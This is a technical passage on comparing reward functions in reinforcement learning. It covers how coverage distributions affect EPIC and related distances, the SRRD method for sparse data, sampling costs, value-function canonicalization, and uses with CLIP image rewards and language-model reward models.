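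The paper's table shows EPIC's ranking changing under two of the distributions, although the text reports only one. In the jail, the regression model drops from first among the learned rewards to third. In the wrong corner, the two AIRL models change places, and the difference between them is far larger than the error of the estimates. The text reports that NPEC's ranking also changes under two distributions, and ERC's under all those it can use. (ERC needs complete episodes, so it can't use shuffled or noise coverage.) By this count EPIC and NPEC are equally sensitive, and their rankings change under the same two distributions as ERC's.

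The paper's claim is correct for all three methods if swaps between the two AIRL models don't count. Ignoring those swaps is somewhat reasonable, since neither reward is useful. EPIC's ranking also changes less seriously in the wrong corner than NPEC's, which puts the regression model behind the state-only AIRL model. EPIC therefore appears to withstand bad coverage somewhat better than NPEC, but by a smaller margin than the paper's text suggests.

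The jail results probably arise because the true reward varies little over such a small area. Small errors in a learned reward can then outweigh the real differences between transitions and lower the correlation. The regression model's distance of 0.705 is a false alarm, since its policy did well.

Under noise coverage, the learned rewards rank in the same order, but their distances change. The regression model's distance is 0.398, about eleven times its distance under random coverage and almost equal to the distance of the useless state-only AIRL model under the mixture. A threshold such as "accept any reward within 0.2" is therefore meaningless unless it specifies the coverage. The same is true of DARD, whose distances in Reacher also changed with the coverage.

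Noise coverage also fails to detect Mirage, even though it is the broadest. Most of its samples are impossible transitions, such as teleporting, and almost none are near the mirage.

### Choosing and reporting coverage

Gleave and colleagues recommend "broad coverage over plausible transitions", which means including whatever an agent might do in the environment where it will be used and leaving out what it could never do. They prefer distributions like their mixture to expert runs or independent sampling. Switching policies within a run matters because pooling separate random and expert runs would hardly have helped with Mirage, which neither policy visits often.

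If expert data are the only option, you can make the expert less precise to widen the coverage slightly. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) does this by taking its expert coverage from a policy that favors good actions but does not always choose them. It also computes every distance a second time, with equal weight on all feasible transitions. Equal weighting is a sensible default in an environment small enough to list, since it covers every transition that can occur.

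In larger environments, the mixture may miss the transitions where a learned reward is wrong. Gleave and colleagues knew where they had put the mirage, but someone testing a learned reward doesn't know where its errors are. The regret bound requires coverage of the transitions made by the best policy for the learned reward, so it would help to add data from runs of a policy trained on that reward, even briefly. This gives up some of the computation saved by avoiding policy training, but training one such policy per candidate may be worthwhile where a bad reward could do real harm. Even with a suitable distribution, a finite sample may contain few of the transitions it covers, as Nyanhongo and colleagues emphasize.

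Computing the distance under several distributions and reporting each result is better than averaging them. If the distances change but the order of the candidates doesn't, the order is probably safe to use, but the sizes of the distances are not. If a candidate is close under some distributions and far away under others, as Mirage is, it agrees with the reward it is compared with in some parts of the environment and disagrees elsewhere. The larger distance isn't necessarily the right one, as the jail example shows.

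To tell whether the problem is the learned reward or the coverage, you can list the transitions that contribute most to the Pearson distance, since it is computed from the squared differences between the standardized canonical rewards. In the calculation with a bonus on 1% of transitions, that 1% accounts for about 85% of the squared distance. If the main contributors are situations the agent could reach, the learned reward needs correcting. If they are impossible transitions, or small fluctuations in an area where the true reward hardly varies, the problem is more likely the coverage.

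Agreement between coverage distributions is weaker evidence than it seems, because they can miss the same part of the environment. Random and expert coverage both gave Mirage a very small distance from the true reward for this reason. A small distance is safer to rely on after checking which parts of the environment the data never reach.

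## Comparing rewards from incomplete data with SRRD

To canonicalize a reward, EPIC and DARD evaluate it on transitions other than the ones they compare. This is easy if the reward is a formula or a neural network, but sometimes the only record of it is a data set of observed transitions and their rewards. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends reward distances particularly for data sets that contain the true rewards. Such data sets usually lack most of the transitions that canonicalization needs.

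Nyanhongo and colleagues call this transition sparsity and say it can arise because too few runs were recorded or because most transitions can't happen. For example, a 10 × 10 grid has 100 states and 10,000 pairs of states, but an agent that moves one cell at a time in four directions can produce fewer than 400 of those pairs. Recording more runs can't add the rest. SRRD (Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance) is meant for both situations.

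### How missing transitions leave shaping behind

EPIC subtracts m(s), the average reward for leaving state s. The sample version estimates this average by drawing N state-action pairs, adding up the rewards for going from s to each of those states, and dividing by N. If the data contain only some of these transitions, the sum has fewer terms but the divisor is still N, so each missing reward counts as zero. Gleave and colleagues designed the estimator for rewards that can be evaluated on any transition, so the error comes from applying it to incomplete data, not from EPIC's definition.

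Shaping with a potential Φ subtracts Φ(s) from every reward for leaving s. If the data contain only a fraction v of those transitions, subtracting m(s) adds back only vΦ(s), leaving −(1 − v)Φ(s) in the canonical reward.

Nyanhongo and colleagues demonstrate this with eight states, one action and γ = 0.5. Every transition has a reward of 1 plus shaping, with random potentials between −20 and 20. The canonical reward should be 0 whatever the potentials are. They computed it for one transition in 1,000 simulations:

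| Share of transitions missing | Standard deviation of the canonical reward |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| about 33% | 2.84 |
| about 77% | 7.36 |

The average stays near 0, but with most transitions missing, a typical error is several times the unshaped reward of 1.

The same thing happens in the two-state example if the data lack the transition 1→0. The action doesn't matter here, so each pair of states counts as one transition. For B, m(1) should be −2.5, but the estimator gives −1/2 = −0.5. For A, the missing reward is 0, so m(1) is still 0.5. On 0→0, 0→1 and 1→1, the canonical values are −0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 for A, and −1, 1 and −1 for B. Their correlation is 0.5, so the EPIC distance is 0.5 even though the two rewards are equivalent.

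Dividing by the number of observed transitions only reduces the distance to 0.25, because the average for leaving state 0 now covers both next states, while the average for leaving state 1 covers only state 1. EPIC's shaping terms cancel only if the next states have the same distribution for every starting state.

### Building the eight-term formula

DARD avoids that requirement by using the actual successors of s and s′. SRRD starts from DARD's terms but replaces the last one with an average over the whole data set, as in EPIC:

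R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S₁) − R(s, A, S₂) − γR(S₃, A, S₄)].

Here S₁ contains successors of s′, S₂ contains successors of s, and S₃ and S₄ contain the starting and ending states of all transitions in the data. Shaping adds the following to this expression:

E[γ²Φ(S₁) − γΦ(S₂) + γΦ(S₃) − γ²Φ(S₄)].

To cancel a potential such as Φ(S₁), we can add the reward for a transition that leaves S₁, since shaping subtracts Φ(S₁) from that reward. Doing this for all four sets adds four terms, but each new transition also ends somewhere and brings in the potential of the state it reaches. These new potentials cancel in pairs if the transitions from S₁ and S₄ end in the same set, S₅, and those from S₂ and S₃ end in the same set, S₆. The result is

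C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S₁) − R(s, A, S₂) − γR(S₃, A, S₄) + γ²R(S₁, A, S₅) − γR(S₂, A, S₆) + γR(S₃, A, S₆) − γ²R(S₄, A, S₅)].

The SRRD distance is the Pearson distance between two rewards transformed in this way. The table lists the six sets, with an example from Nyanhongo and colleagues for the transition x₀→x₁ in a ten-state graph where x₆ and x₈ are terminal.

| Set | Contents | In the example |
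|---|---|---|
| S₁ | successors of s′ | x₂, x₅, x₆, x₉ |
| S₂ | non-terminal successors of s | x₁, x₃, x₄, x₅, x₇ |
| S₃ | all starting states | all except x₆ and x₈ |
| S₄ | all ending states | all except x₀ |
| S₅ | successors of S₁ | x₂, x₄, x₆, x₇, x₈ |
| S₆ | successors of S₂ | all except x₀ and x₇ |

The last two terms of the formula are the most likely to need transitions that are missing from the data, because S₆ contains successors of S₂, not of S₃, and S₅ contains successors of S₁, not of S₄. They should rarely lack data entirely, though, because S₂ is part of S₃, so every observed transition from S₂ to S₆ also counts as one from S₃ to S₆. The same is true of S₁ and S₄ for transitions to S₅. Each further round of cancellation would multiply the leftover potentials by another factor of γ, but Nyanhongo and colleagues stop here because every round needs more sets and more computation.

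With 1→0 missing from the two-state data, the distances between A and B are:

| Method | Dividing by all pairs | Dividing by observed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson distance on the raw rewards | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| EPIC | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| DARD | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| SRRD | 0 | 0 |

SRRD is exact here because the missing transition affects pairs of terms that cancel, which won't happen in general. It also can't recover information that the data lack. The SRRD distance between A and C is 1 on these data, compared with 0.707 when all four transitions are present. The distance is larger because, without 1→0, the data show a choice only in state 0, where A and C disagree.

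SRRD can also help when the full reward function is available. The copy of A with an extra 1,000 on an impossible transition is at distance 0.85 from A under EPIC, 1 under DARD and 0 under SRRD. The bad value enters only the last two terms, and in this environment it changes them by the same amount for every transition. A bad value could still affect the distance in environments where the distribution of S₅ or S₆ varies from state to state. SRRD does not remove S′-redistribution either.

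### What the error bounds prove

Nyanhongo and colleagues compare how much shaping each method can leave behind when applied to a sample. Let M be the largest absolute potential, Z the largest absolute reward before shaping, and n the number of terms that the data can supply. They define the relative shaping error as the leftover shaping, ignoring constants, divided by nZ, which is an upper limit on the size of the unshaped canonical reward.

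These are the worst cases:

| Method | Leftover shaping | Limit on leftover | Terms remaining | Bound on relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC | γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) | 2M | 2 | M/Z |
| DARD | γ²E[Φ(S″)] − γE[Φ(S′)] | 2M | 3 | 2M/3Z |
| SRRD | γ³E[Φ(S₅)] − γ²E[Φ(S₆)] | 2M | 6 | M/3Z |

The theorem assumes that the two rewards differ only by shaping, that their samples contain the same transitions, and that at least one unshaped reward is nonzero. It also assumes that almost nothing is missing from the terms that pair a set of states with its own successors.

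A method with a smaller upper bound does not necessarily have a smaller error. For example, a relative error of 0.1M/Z is consistent with all three bounds. The limit on the leftover shaping is 2M for every method, so the order of the bounds depends only on the number of terms in each formula. Adding an average to SRRD's formula and subtracting it again would lower the bound further without changing any distance. Nyanhongo and colleagues acknowledge that the order may not hold in practice, because the actual rewards can be much smaller than nZ.

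The leftover shaping is better evidence for SRRD. With γ = 0.7, the value used in the experiments on missing transitions, it is at most 1.7M for EPIC, 1.19M for DARD and 0.83M for SRRD. EPIC's leftover also contains the potentials of single states, while SRRD's contains averages over groups of states, which usually vary less. With γ = 0.99, the three bounds are almost equal (1.99M, 1.97M and 1.95M), so any advantage for SRRD would have to come from the averaging.

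The assumption about successors is stronger than it looks, because the sample formula averages over every pairing of a state in S₂ with a state in S₆. For a cell in the middle of a grid, S₂ contains its four neighbors and S₆ contains nine cells. Only 16 of these 36 pairs are single moves, so the other 20 are missing even if the data include every possible move.

### The regret bound

SRRD has a regret bound similar to EPIC's. If an agent acts optimally for R₂ when the true reward is R₁, its regret is at most

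32 K ‖R₁‖₂ D / (1 − γ),

where D is the SRRD distance. The factor is 32 instead of EPIC's 16 because the formula has eight terms instead of four. K again limits how much more likely a transition can be under an optimal policy than under the coverage distribution.

The bound gives no guarantee if the data lack a transition that one of the optimal policies makes, so it is least useful where data are scarce. It can apply when data are sparse because most transitions are impossible, but often does not when the data come from too few runs. It also applies to the exact canonical reward, not to an estimate that counts missing rewards as zero.

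The proof also assumes that S₃ and S₄ have the same distribution, which makes the canonical reward a shaped version of the original. This assumption is nearly true for long runs, where the agent leaves almost every state it reaches, but less accurate for short episodes that always begin in the same place. One step of the proof bounds the norm of part of a reward by the norm of the whole, which works for the square root of a plain sum of squares but can fail for the root mean square in EPIC's bound.

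### Tests with missing transitions

Nyanhongo and colleagues tested the methods in Gridworld and a simplified Bouncing Balls, both on 20 × 20 grids. They generated a reward for every transition and a shaped version of it, with shaping between one and five times as large as the reward. Because the two versions differ only by shaping, the correct distance between them is 0. An agent acting at random then produced a separate sample from each version, using between 1 and 2,000 runs. The samples could contain different transitions, and the distances cover only the ones they shared. Each plotted point averages 200 trials.

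To test limited sampling, the researchers had the agent jump to a random state 10% of the time, so that more runs kept adding new transitions. SRRD needed the least data to approach 0, generally followed by DARD and then EPIC. All three generally beat the Pearson distance on the raw rewards, and EPIC and DARD improved as coverage increased. To test restricted movement, they removed the jumps, which kept coverage below 10% however many runs they recorded. SRRD again had the smallest distances by a clear margin, while EPIC was hardly better than the raw Pearson distance.

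The correct distance was 0 in every test, so a method that returned 0 for every pair would get a perfect score. The tests therefore can't show whether a method distinguishes rewards that really differ.

The researchers also tried two ways of handling the gaps. Dividing by the number of observed transitions generally made the distances more accurate when data were sparse, and SRRD still did best. Filling in missing rewards by linear regression helped when the reward was a polynomial in the agent's position and other features, but reduced accuracy when the reward was random or sinusoidal. All the methods lost their advantage over the raw Pearson distance when the researchers added random noise of up to five times the largest reward, because canonicalization removes only shaping.

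SRRD values can also be misleadingly large for rewards that differ only by shaping. On a 15 × 15 grid, Nyanhongo and colleagues compared two shaped samples of the same learned reward. The SRRD distance was about 0.58 even when they used every feasible transition, and between 0.56 and 0.64 when different policies collected the data. EPIC and DARD gave 0.63 to 0.70. Nyanhongo and colleagues treat 0.58 as the benchmark for judging the sampling policies, but the correct distance is 0. A distance of 0.58 corresponds to a correlation of only 0.33, and unrelated rewards are about 0.7 apart.

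The missing pairs in S₂ and S₆ are a likely cause. Before relying on an SRRD distance from a sparse data set, you can add random shaping to one of the rewards and measure the distance between the shaped and original versions on the same transitions. If that distance is 0.5, a distance of 0.5 between two other rewards on those data is weak evidence of whether they are equivalent.

### Identifying agents by their rewards

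The second experiment tests whether SRRD can separate different rewards. Nyanhongo and colleagues collected behavior from several kinds of agent in each of seven domains and computed many reward functions for each kind. A nearest-neighbor classifier then labeled each test reward with the most common kind of agent among the k closest training rewards. Higher accuracy means that the distance is better at grouping rewards from the same kind of agent.

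Besides Gridworld and Bouncing Balls, the domains were a drone battle, the video games StarCraft II and Montezuma's Revenge, Robomimic and MIMIC-IV. Robomimic is a collection of demonstrations of robot manipulation tasks. The classifier had to distinguish demonstrations by a single human expert, by a machine and by a mixture of people. MIMIC-IV contains hospital records. The researchers treated diagnoses as states and treatments as actions, and the classifier had to assign 409 patients to five groups of diagnoses.

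Each domain had hand-written rewards and rewards from three inverse reinforcement learning methods: maximum entropy, AIRL, and PTIRL, which looks for a reward that ranks one agent's runs above those of other agents. This made 28 cases, each with 200 trials. The table shows the percentage of correct labels in some of them:

| Domain and reward | Raw Pearson | EPIC | DARD | SRRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
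| Gridworld, hand-written | 69.8 | 69.3 | 70.0 | 75.8 |
| Drone battle, PTIRL | 52.5 | 63.7 | 65.1 | 78.3 |
| StarCraft II, hand-written | 65.5 | 67.4 | 69.5 | 76.5 |
| StarCraft II, AIRL | 75.1 | 75.3 | 78.1 | 77.0 |
| Robomimic, AIRL | 85.9 | 87.1 | 86.3 | 91.8 |
| MIMIC-IV, AIRL | 56.5 | 60.7 | 57.6 | 63.3 |
| MIMIC-IV, PTIRL | 58.9 | 61.4 | 60.3 | 60.9 |

SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of the 28 cases, than DARD in 24, and than the raw Pearson distance in all 28. Its leads were often small, with medians between 2 and 3 points over both EPIC and DARD. The significance tests treat the 200 trials as independent, but in MIMIC-IV they all use the same 409 patients, so the evidence there is weaker than the p-values indicate. The largest group in MIMIC-IV has 187 of the 409 patients, so always guessing that group would be right about 46% of the time.

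The raw Pearson distance was within 5 points of SRRD in half of the cases, and EPIC's median lead over the raw distance was only about 2 points. AIRL is designed to avoid unwanted shaping, and removing shaping helps little if the rewards contain little of it. The experiment doesn't measure regret. Rewards from the same agent may be easy to group even if a policy trained on one would do badly under another.

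Canonicalization is unnecessary when both rewards depend only on the state the agent reaches. In that case, m(s) is the same for every s, and EPIC's canonicalization only subtracts a constant. The Pearson distance between the raw rewards then equals EPIC and can be computed without the missing transitions. *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (2026) uses this simplification, under the name EPIC, in a benchmark that compares predicted and true rewards along recorded runs. But its predictors can also use earlier observations and actions. If their outputs depend on more than the state reached, the simplified distance no longer removes shaping.

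## Estimating the distances in large environments

You can compute the averages in these distances exactly in the two-state example. A robot arm with continuous joint angles has infinitely many states, so you have to estimate the averages from samples. Sampling takes computing time and introduces errors, which affect some methods much more than others.

### Two batches of samples for EPIC

To estimate EPIC, Gleave and colleagues draw a batch of N_V transitions from the coverage distribution and a batch of N_M state-action pairs from the distributions used for canonicalization. The calculation has three steps:

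1. For every state s that a transition leaves or reaches, estimate m(s), the average reward for leaving s, as the mean of R(s, u, x) over all pairs (x, u) in the second batch. The state x in each pair serves as the next state.
2. Compute R(s, a, s′) − m(s) + γm(s′) for every transition in the first batch.
3. Do the same for the other reward, using the same two batches, and compute the Pearson distance between the results.

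The exact formula also subtracts γm̄. The algorithm leaves this term out because it is the same for every transition and so doesn't affect the correlation. Estimating it would take another N_M² reward evaluations.

The estimates of m(s) contain sampling error, but shaping still does not affect the distance. Shaping with a potential Φ changes the estimate of m(s) by γΦ̄ − Φ(s), where Φ̄ is the average potential of the states in the second batch. The potentials of s and s′ therefore cancel exactly in step 2, and the remainder, −γ(1 − γ)Φ̄, is the same for every transition. This requires all transitions to share one second batch. With new pairs for each transition, the remainder would vary, and equivalent rewards would no longer have a distance of zero.

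In the two-state example, suppose the second batch contains a single pair, with state 0. The estimated canonical rewards of A and B are then both 0, 1, 0, 1, so their distance is still 0. But the estimated distance between A and C is 0.816 instead of the correct 0.707. If the pair contained state 1, the estimate would be 0.577. A small second batch therefore distorts only the distances between rewards that really differ.

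Gleave and colleagues used 32,768 samples in each batch, but smaller batches are often enough. If the data are independent and roughly normal, an estimated distance of 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.012 with 1,000 transitions. The error is larger when transitions come from the same run, because they resemble each other. Rare transitions with extreme rewards, like those near the mirage in Point Maze, require much larger samples.

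### Running times and reward evaluations

Gleave and colleagues timed 25 comparisons among five rewards in PointMass, the task of moving along a line to a goal:

| Method | Time in seconds | Environment steps | Reward evaluations | Widest 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC, quick | 17 | 8,192 | 17 million | 0.023 |
| EPIC, full | 6,738 | 65,536 | 1.07 billion | 0.006 |
| ERC | 1,376 | 6.6 million | 6.6 million | 0.016 |
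| Policy training | 14,745 | 75 million | 75 million | not given |
| NPEC | 29,769 | 75 million | 75 million | 0.316 |

The quick version of EPIC uses batches of 4,096 and three random seeds, while the full version uses batches of 32,768 and 30 seeds. The policy training time is an estimate for 15 runs, three for each reward, based on a single run of about 16 minutes. Fifteen runs of a million steps would use 15 million evaluations, not 75 million. The paper's main text gives 31 hours for NPEC instead of the 8.3 hours listed here.

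The full version of EPIC takes almost half as long as training the policies, so most of the time saved comes from accepting a slightly less precise estimate. PointMass is also very easy to learn. In a harder task, policy training would take longer, but EPIC would not necessarily need more samples.

If the reward is slow to evaluate, training policies could take less time than computing EPIC with batches of this size. The rewards here were short formulas, which an ordinary processor evaluated so quickly that a GPU gave no benefit. At 1,000 evaluations per second, a plausible speed for a large neural network, 17 million evaluations would take almost 5 hours and 1.07 billion would take more than 12 days. The true totals are higher, because the counts for EPIC equal N_V × N_M, which covers only one average for one reward and one seed. With two averages per transition, five rewards and three seeds,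 even the quick version needs about 500 million evaluations.

DARD and SRRD need on the order of N_V × N_M² evaluations. DARD's last term averages the reward over every pairing of a next state of s with a next state of s′, and both sets change from one transition to the next. SRRD also averages over pairings of sets that depend on the transition. With 4,096 transitions and 17 million evaluations, EPIC can use 4,096 samples for each average, but DARD can use only 64 next states of s and 64 of s′. This may be enough for DARD, since the states that can follow a given state are usually similar.

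Many rewards ignore some of their inputs, and EPIC then needs far fewer evaluations:

| The reward depends on | Canonical reward, apart from a constant | Evaluations per transition |
|---|---|---|
| the next state, or the action and next state | R(s, a, s′) | 1 |
| the current state | γR(s′) | 1 |
| the current state and action | R(s, a) − E[R(s, A)] + γE[R(s′, A)] | 1, plus 2 for each sampled action |
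| all three | the full formula | 1, plus 2 for each pair in the second batch |

For example, if the reward depends only on the current state, m(s) equals R(s). Subtracting m(s) removes the original reward and leaves γR(s′). Comparing this reward with one that depends only on the next state therefore requires evaluating both at s′, because evaluating the first at s would give the wrong distance.

### Learning a value function

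Value-adjusted leveling (VAL), the canonicalization used in the most practical STARC metrics, requires the value function V of a fixed policy. For large environments, Skalse and colleagues propose training a neural network to predict V from transitions collected by that policy, which can act at random. For each transition (s, a, s′), training moves the network's value for s toward R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′), the reward plus the discounted value that the network currently gives the next state.

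To canonicalize the reward for a state and action, you then sample next states S′ from the environment or a simulator and average R(s, a, S′) + γV(S′) − V(s). One sample is enough if transitions are deterministic, but if they are random, too few samples add noise to every canonical reward.

You can also estimate the norms from samples. Over n transitions, the L2 norm is √n times the root mean square, and the √n cancels when you divide each canonical reward by its norm and measure the distance. You can therefore replace sums over all transitions with averages over a random sample, even when the states are continuous. Skalse and colleagues also suggest subtracting each canonical reward's average and using the Pearson distance for the normalization and distance steps.

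### Does a value function cost too much?

Nyanhongo and colleagues find it somewhat contradictory to use value functions in a method meant to avoid the computation needed to learn a policy. Computing a value function is also iterative, and they argue that it can take about as much computation as learning a policy by a method such as value iteration. They consider only distances that require neither a value function nor a learned policy.

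Any fixed policy will do, so the value network only has to predict the results of following that one policy. Training it doesn't require searching for better actions or changing the policy. The same recorded runs can also be reused for every reward. Someone comparing 20 candidates can collect one set of runs, compute each candidate's rewards on it and train 20 value networks, while the rollout method needs new runs for every candidate. In a small environment, solving one system of linear equations gives the exact values of a fixed policy. Policy iteration, a standard way to find an optimal policy, solves such a system for every policy it tries.

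Second, V may come from an easier environment. The easiest is one where the next state is random whatever the agent does. V(s) is then m(s) plus a constant, so you can estimate it by averaging, without any training. EPIC makes this adjustment, so it can be seen as the version of this idea that needs the least computation. Its weakness, shared by every V taken from another environment, is that S′-redistribution can affect the distance.

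The objection is correct about environment steps, because quick EPIC needs only 8,192 and training a value network usually needs many more. It is weaker for reward evaluations, because training for a million steps and then canonicalizing 32,768 transitions with one next state each takes about a million evaluations, around a thousandth of the count for full EPIC. VAL may therefore need less computation if the reward is a large network and the simulator is fast. Skalse and colleagues say that STARC metrics take little computation, but they give no running time for their test in a continuous environment.

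### A shaped copy estimated at 0.90

That test used Reacher, where a robot arm moves its tip to a target. A state consists of 11 numbers and an action of two. The true reward is minus the distance to the target, minus a penalty on large actions. Skalse and colleagues compared it with four others:

- a shaped copy, whose potential is a random weighted sum of the 11 state numbers plus a constant;
- a "second peak" reward, which also subtracts 0.2 times the distance to a second target;
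- a random reward, which is a random weighted sum of the numbers in s, a and s′;
- the negative of the true reward.

They trained a four-layer value network for a policy that acts at random and used L2 norms, so distances run from 0 to 2:

| Reward | Estimated distance from the true reward | Correct distance |
|---|---|---|
| Shaped copy | 0.90 | 0 |
| Second peak | 1.26 | probably small |
| Random | 1.38 | about 1.41 if unrelated |
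| Negative | 1.71 | 2 |

Skalse and colleagues say that the estimates are larger than the real distances, probably because summing absolute values makes all noise positive. This fits the estimate for the shaped copy, but the estimate for the negative reward is smaller than the real distance. A more complete explanation is that separately trained networks make unrelated errors, which weaken the correlation between any two canonical rewards and move the estimated distances toward √2, or about 1.41. If errors make up a share f of each canonical reward's mean square, identical rewards appear to be √(2f) apart and opposite rewards √(4 − 2f), while unrelated rewards stay at √2. The estimate for the shaped copy corresponds to an f of about 0.40, and the estimate for the negative reward to about 0.55.

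Two features of the test could have made the errors this large. The test used a γ of 0.99, so values can be up to 100 times as large as rewards, and a 1% error in a value can be as large as the reward itself. Skalse and colleagues also sampled states uniformly when they computed the distances, and the network may have predicted poorly in states that the random policy seldom visits.

The four estimates are in the order Skalse and colleagues expected, and they consider this good enough for ranking rewards, which may be true when the rewards differ as much as these do. But the reward with a second peak adds only a small term to the true reward, and its estimated distance is much closer to the random reward's than to the shaped copy's. Each distance is also a single estimate with no measure of spread, so it is unclear whether the order would hold in a second run. Two good candidates would therefore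 be hard to tell apart, and a regret bound based on a distance of 0.90 is too loose to be useful.

The paper also describes a reward that equals the true one on possible transitions and is random elsewhere, but reports no distance for it. That distance would have been informative, because ignoring impossible transitions is one of VAL's main advantages.

Errors do less harm if both rewards share them, as they do in the sampling algorithm for EPIC. VAL can achieve this by fitting V as a weighted sum of fixed features, using the same runs for every reward. With least-squares temporal-difference learning, a standard method of this kind, the estimated V of the negative reward is exactly minus that of the true reward. Shaping also cancels exactly if the potential is a weighted sum of the features. In Reacher, including the 11 state numbers and a constant among the features would be enough for this,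 even if the resulting V were inaccurate.

### Rewards computed from images

Evaluating an image-based reward requires rendering a picture and running a large network on it, so it helps to keep the number of evaluations low. In *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023) chose tasks for which EPIC needs only one evaluation per transition. They used CLIP, a model trained on captioned images that represents pictures and sentences as vectors. The reward for reaching a state is the cosine similarity between the vectors for a picture of that state and a sentence such as "a humanoid robot kneeling".

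The true reward in these tasks is 1 in goal states and 0 elsewhere. Both rewards depend only on the state reached, so EPIC is the Pearson distance between the raw rewards. Because the true reward has only two values, the correlation simplifies to

ρ = (g − h)√(p(1 − p)) / σ,

where g and h are the average CLIP rewards in goal states and other states, p is the share of goal states, and σ is the standard deviation of the CLIP reward over all states. The distance therefore measures how well CLIP separates goal states from the rest. If a fifth of the states are goals and their average reward is one standard deviation higher, ρ is 0.4 and the distance is 0.55.

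Rocamonde and colleagues had no formula for the true reward in kneeling and the other humanoid tasks, so one of them labeled images by whether they showed a goal state. For the kneeling task, they compared four CLIP models of different sizes with these labels. The EPIC distance fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of model size. They also trained agents on each model's reward, with two seeds. The success rate was 0% for the three smaller models and 100% for the largest. The distance ranked the largest model first, but its smooth decline did not show how large a model had to be for training to succeed.

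Binary labels make the size of the distance hard to interpret. For example, a reward may be spread evenly between 0 and 1 and rank every goal state above every other state. Its distance from the labels is still 0.26 if half of the states are goals, and 0.56 if only 5% are. Distances for different tasks are therefore not comparable unless goal states are about equally common in both data sets.

Rocamonde and colleagues also write that the quality of the best policy for the CLIP reward depends entirely on ρ. This claim is too strong. Suppose an agent can go to any of 1,000 equally common states and stay there, and the true reward is 1 in 500 goal states and 0 in the rest. The learned reward is the same except in one non-goal state, where CLIP's error on the image produces a reward of 2. The distance between the two rewards is only 0.06, but the best policy for the learned reward goes to that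 state and never reaches a goal.

The labeled images could easily miss such a state. They came from checkpoints of a training run with the largest CLIP model, so they show where that model's reward led the agent. An agent trained on a smaller model's reward may go to other states.

A second experiment is also a reason for caution about small improvements in the distance. Rocamonde and colleagues adjusted the reward with a second sentence that describes the robot without the task, to remove irrelevant features of the picture. This reduced the distance for kneeling with all four models, and reduced it most for the small ones. But the adjustment did not improve performance on three tasks at which the agent had failed or only partly succeeded.

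Koussios, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning*, used EPIC to check whether fine-tuning brings a CLIP reward closer to the true one. Their method trains the reward to respect simple facts about the task, without using the true reward. In CartPole, where a cart balances a pole, a picture and its mirror image should have similar rewards. In MountainCar, similar states should have similar rewards. They averaged the results after fine-tuning over five seeds:

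| Environment | EPIC distance before | EPIC distance after |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 0.431 | 0.278 |
| MountainCar | 0.311 | 0.233 |
| Reach (robot arm) | 0.344 | 0.313 |
| ReposeCube (robot hand) | 0.296 | 0.261 |

All four reductions are larger than the variation between seeds, and agents trained on the fine-tuned rewards also learned faster. However, the "before" column doesn't show how good an unmodified CLIP reward is, because Koussios and colleagues had already partly trained these models to predict the true reward. A distance of zero may be impossible, because the true reward in CartPole penalizes how fast the pole turns, and a single picture shows the pole's angle but not its speed.

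*Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations* (2025) trains an image-based reward to minimize the EPIC distance, which is possible because the correlation used to compute the distance changes smoothly with the rewards. A small distance on the training data only shows that training worked, so testing such a reward requires new transitions and preferably another measure.

### Rewards for text

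We can treat a language model's answer as an episode. The state is the prompt x and the text so far, each action adds a token, and the reward model usually gives one score r(x, y) when the answer y is complete. Rewards are normally not discounted, so γ = 1 and shaping adds a total of Φ(end) − Φ(x) over the whole answer. Φ(end) must be zero because the episode stops there, so shaping adds the same amount, −Φ(x), to every answer to a prompt.

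Two reward models are therefore equivalent if they differ by an offset b(x) that depends only on the prompt, or by a positive scale factor common to all prompts. The offset changes every policy's average score by the same amount, so it doesn't affect their ranking. It also has no effect when training penalizes moving away from the original model with weight β. The best policy then multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor proportional to exp(r/β), and the offset cancels because it scales this factor equally for all answers to a prompt. Scale matters here, since doubling the reward has the same effect as halving β. Two reward models at distance zero may therefore need different penalty weights to produce the same policy.

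Such offsets are common in practice. Under the Bradley–Terry model, comparisons between answers to the same prompt do not determine b(x) at all. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. The implied score for an answer is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the trained model to its probability under the original model. Rearranging the formula for the best policy for r shows that this score equals r/β plus a term that depends only on the prompt.

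You should therefore subtract each prompt's average score before comparing two reward models. Consider three models that score three answers to each of two prompts:

| Reward model | Scores for prompt 1 | Scores for prompt 2 |
|---|---|---|
| P | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Q | 11, 12, 13 | 1, 2, 3 |
| S | 13, 12, 11 | 3, 2, 1 |

P and Q are equivalent, while Q and S rank the answers to each prompt in opposite orders. But the Pearson distance between the raw scores is 0.65 for P and Q and 0.16 for Q and S, because most of the variation in the scores comes from differences between prompts. After centering the scores within each prompt, the distance is 0 for P and Q and 1 for Q and S.

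EPIC's canonicalization doesn't solve this problem well. If you treat the finished text as the state reached, the reward depends only on that state, so EPIC subtracts the same constant for all prompts and leaves the offsets in place. If you treat the prompt as the state and the whole answer as the action, EPIC subtracts the average score of answers drawn independently of the prompt, such as a proof offered in reply to a request for a recipe. This cancels the offsets, but the reward model's training data probably contains few such pairs, so their average score could vary arbitrarily between prompts and create new offsets.

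A better method is to sample several answers to each prompt from one fixed language model and subtract their average score from each answer's score. This is VAL with the language model as the fixed policy and the average score as the prompt's value. It doesn't need a value network, so the objection about computation does not apply. With 1,000 prompts and 16 answers to each, a comparison takes 16,000 evaluations per reward model. Even a few answers per prompt are enough if there are many prompts, because centering on the average of n answers multiplies the expected variances and covariance within prompts by the same factor, (n − 1)/n, which cancels in the correlation.

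One can also compute a separate correlation for each prompt and average the results. This ignores differences in scale between prompts, even though they can affect the ordering of policies. Doubling all of a reward model's scores for medical questions doesn't change the best answer to any question, but a policy that does well on medical questions and badly on others may then rank above one with the opposite strengths. Separate correlations also give full weight to prompts whose answers are all about equally good, where most of the variation may be noise. Pooling the centered scores avoids both problems.

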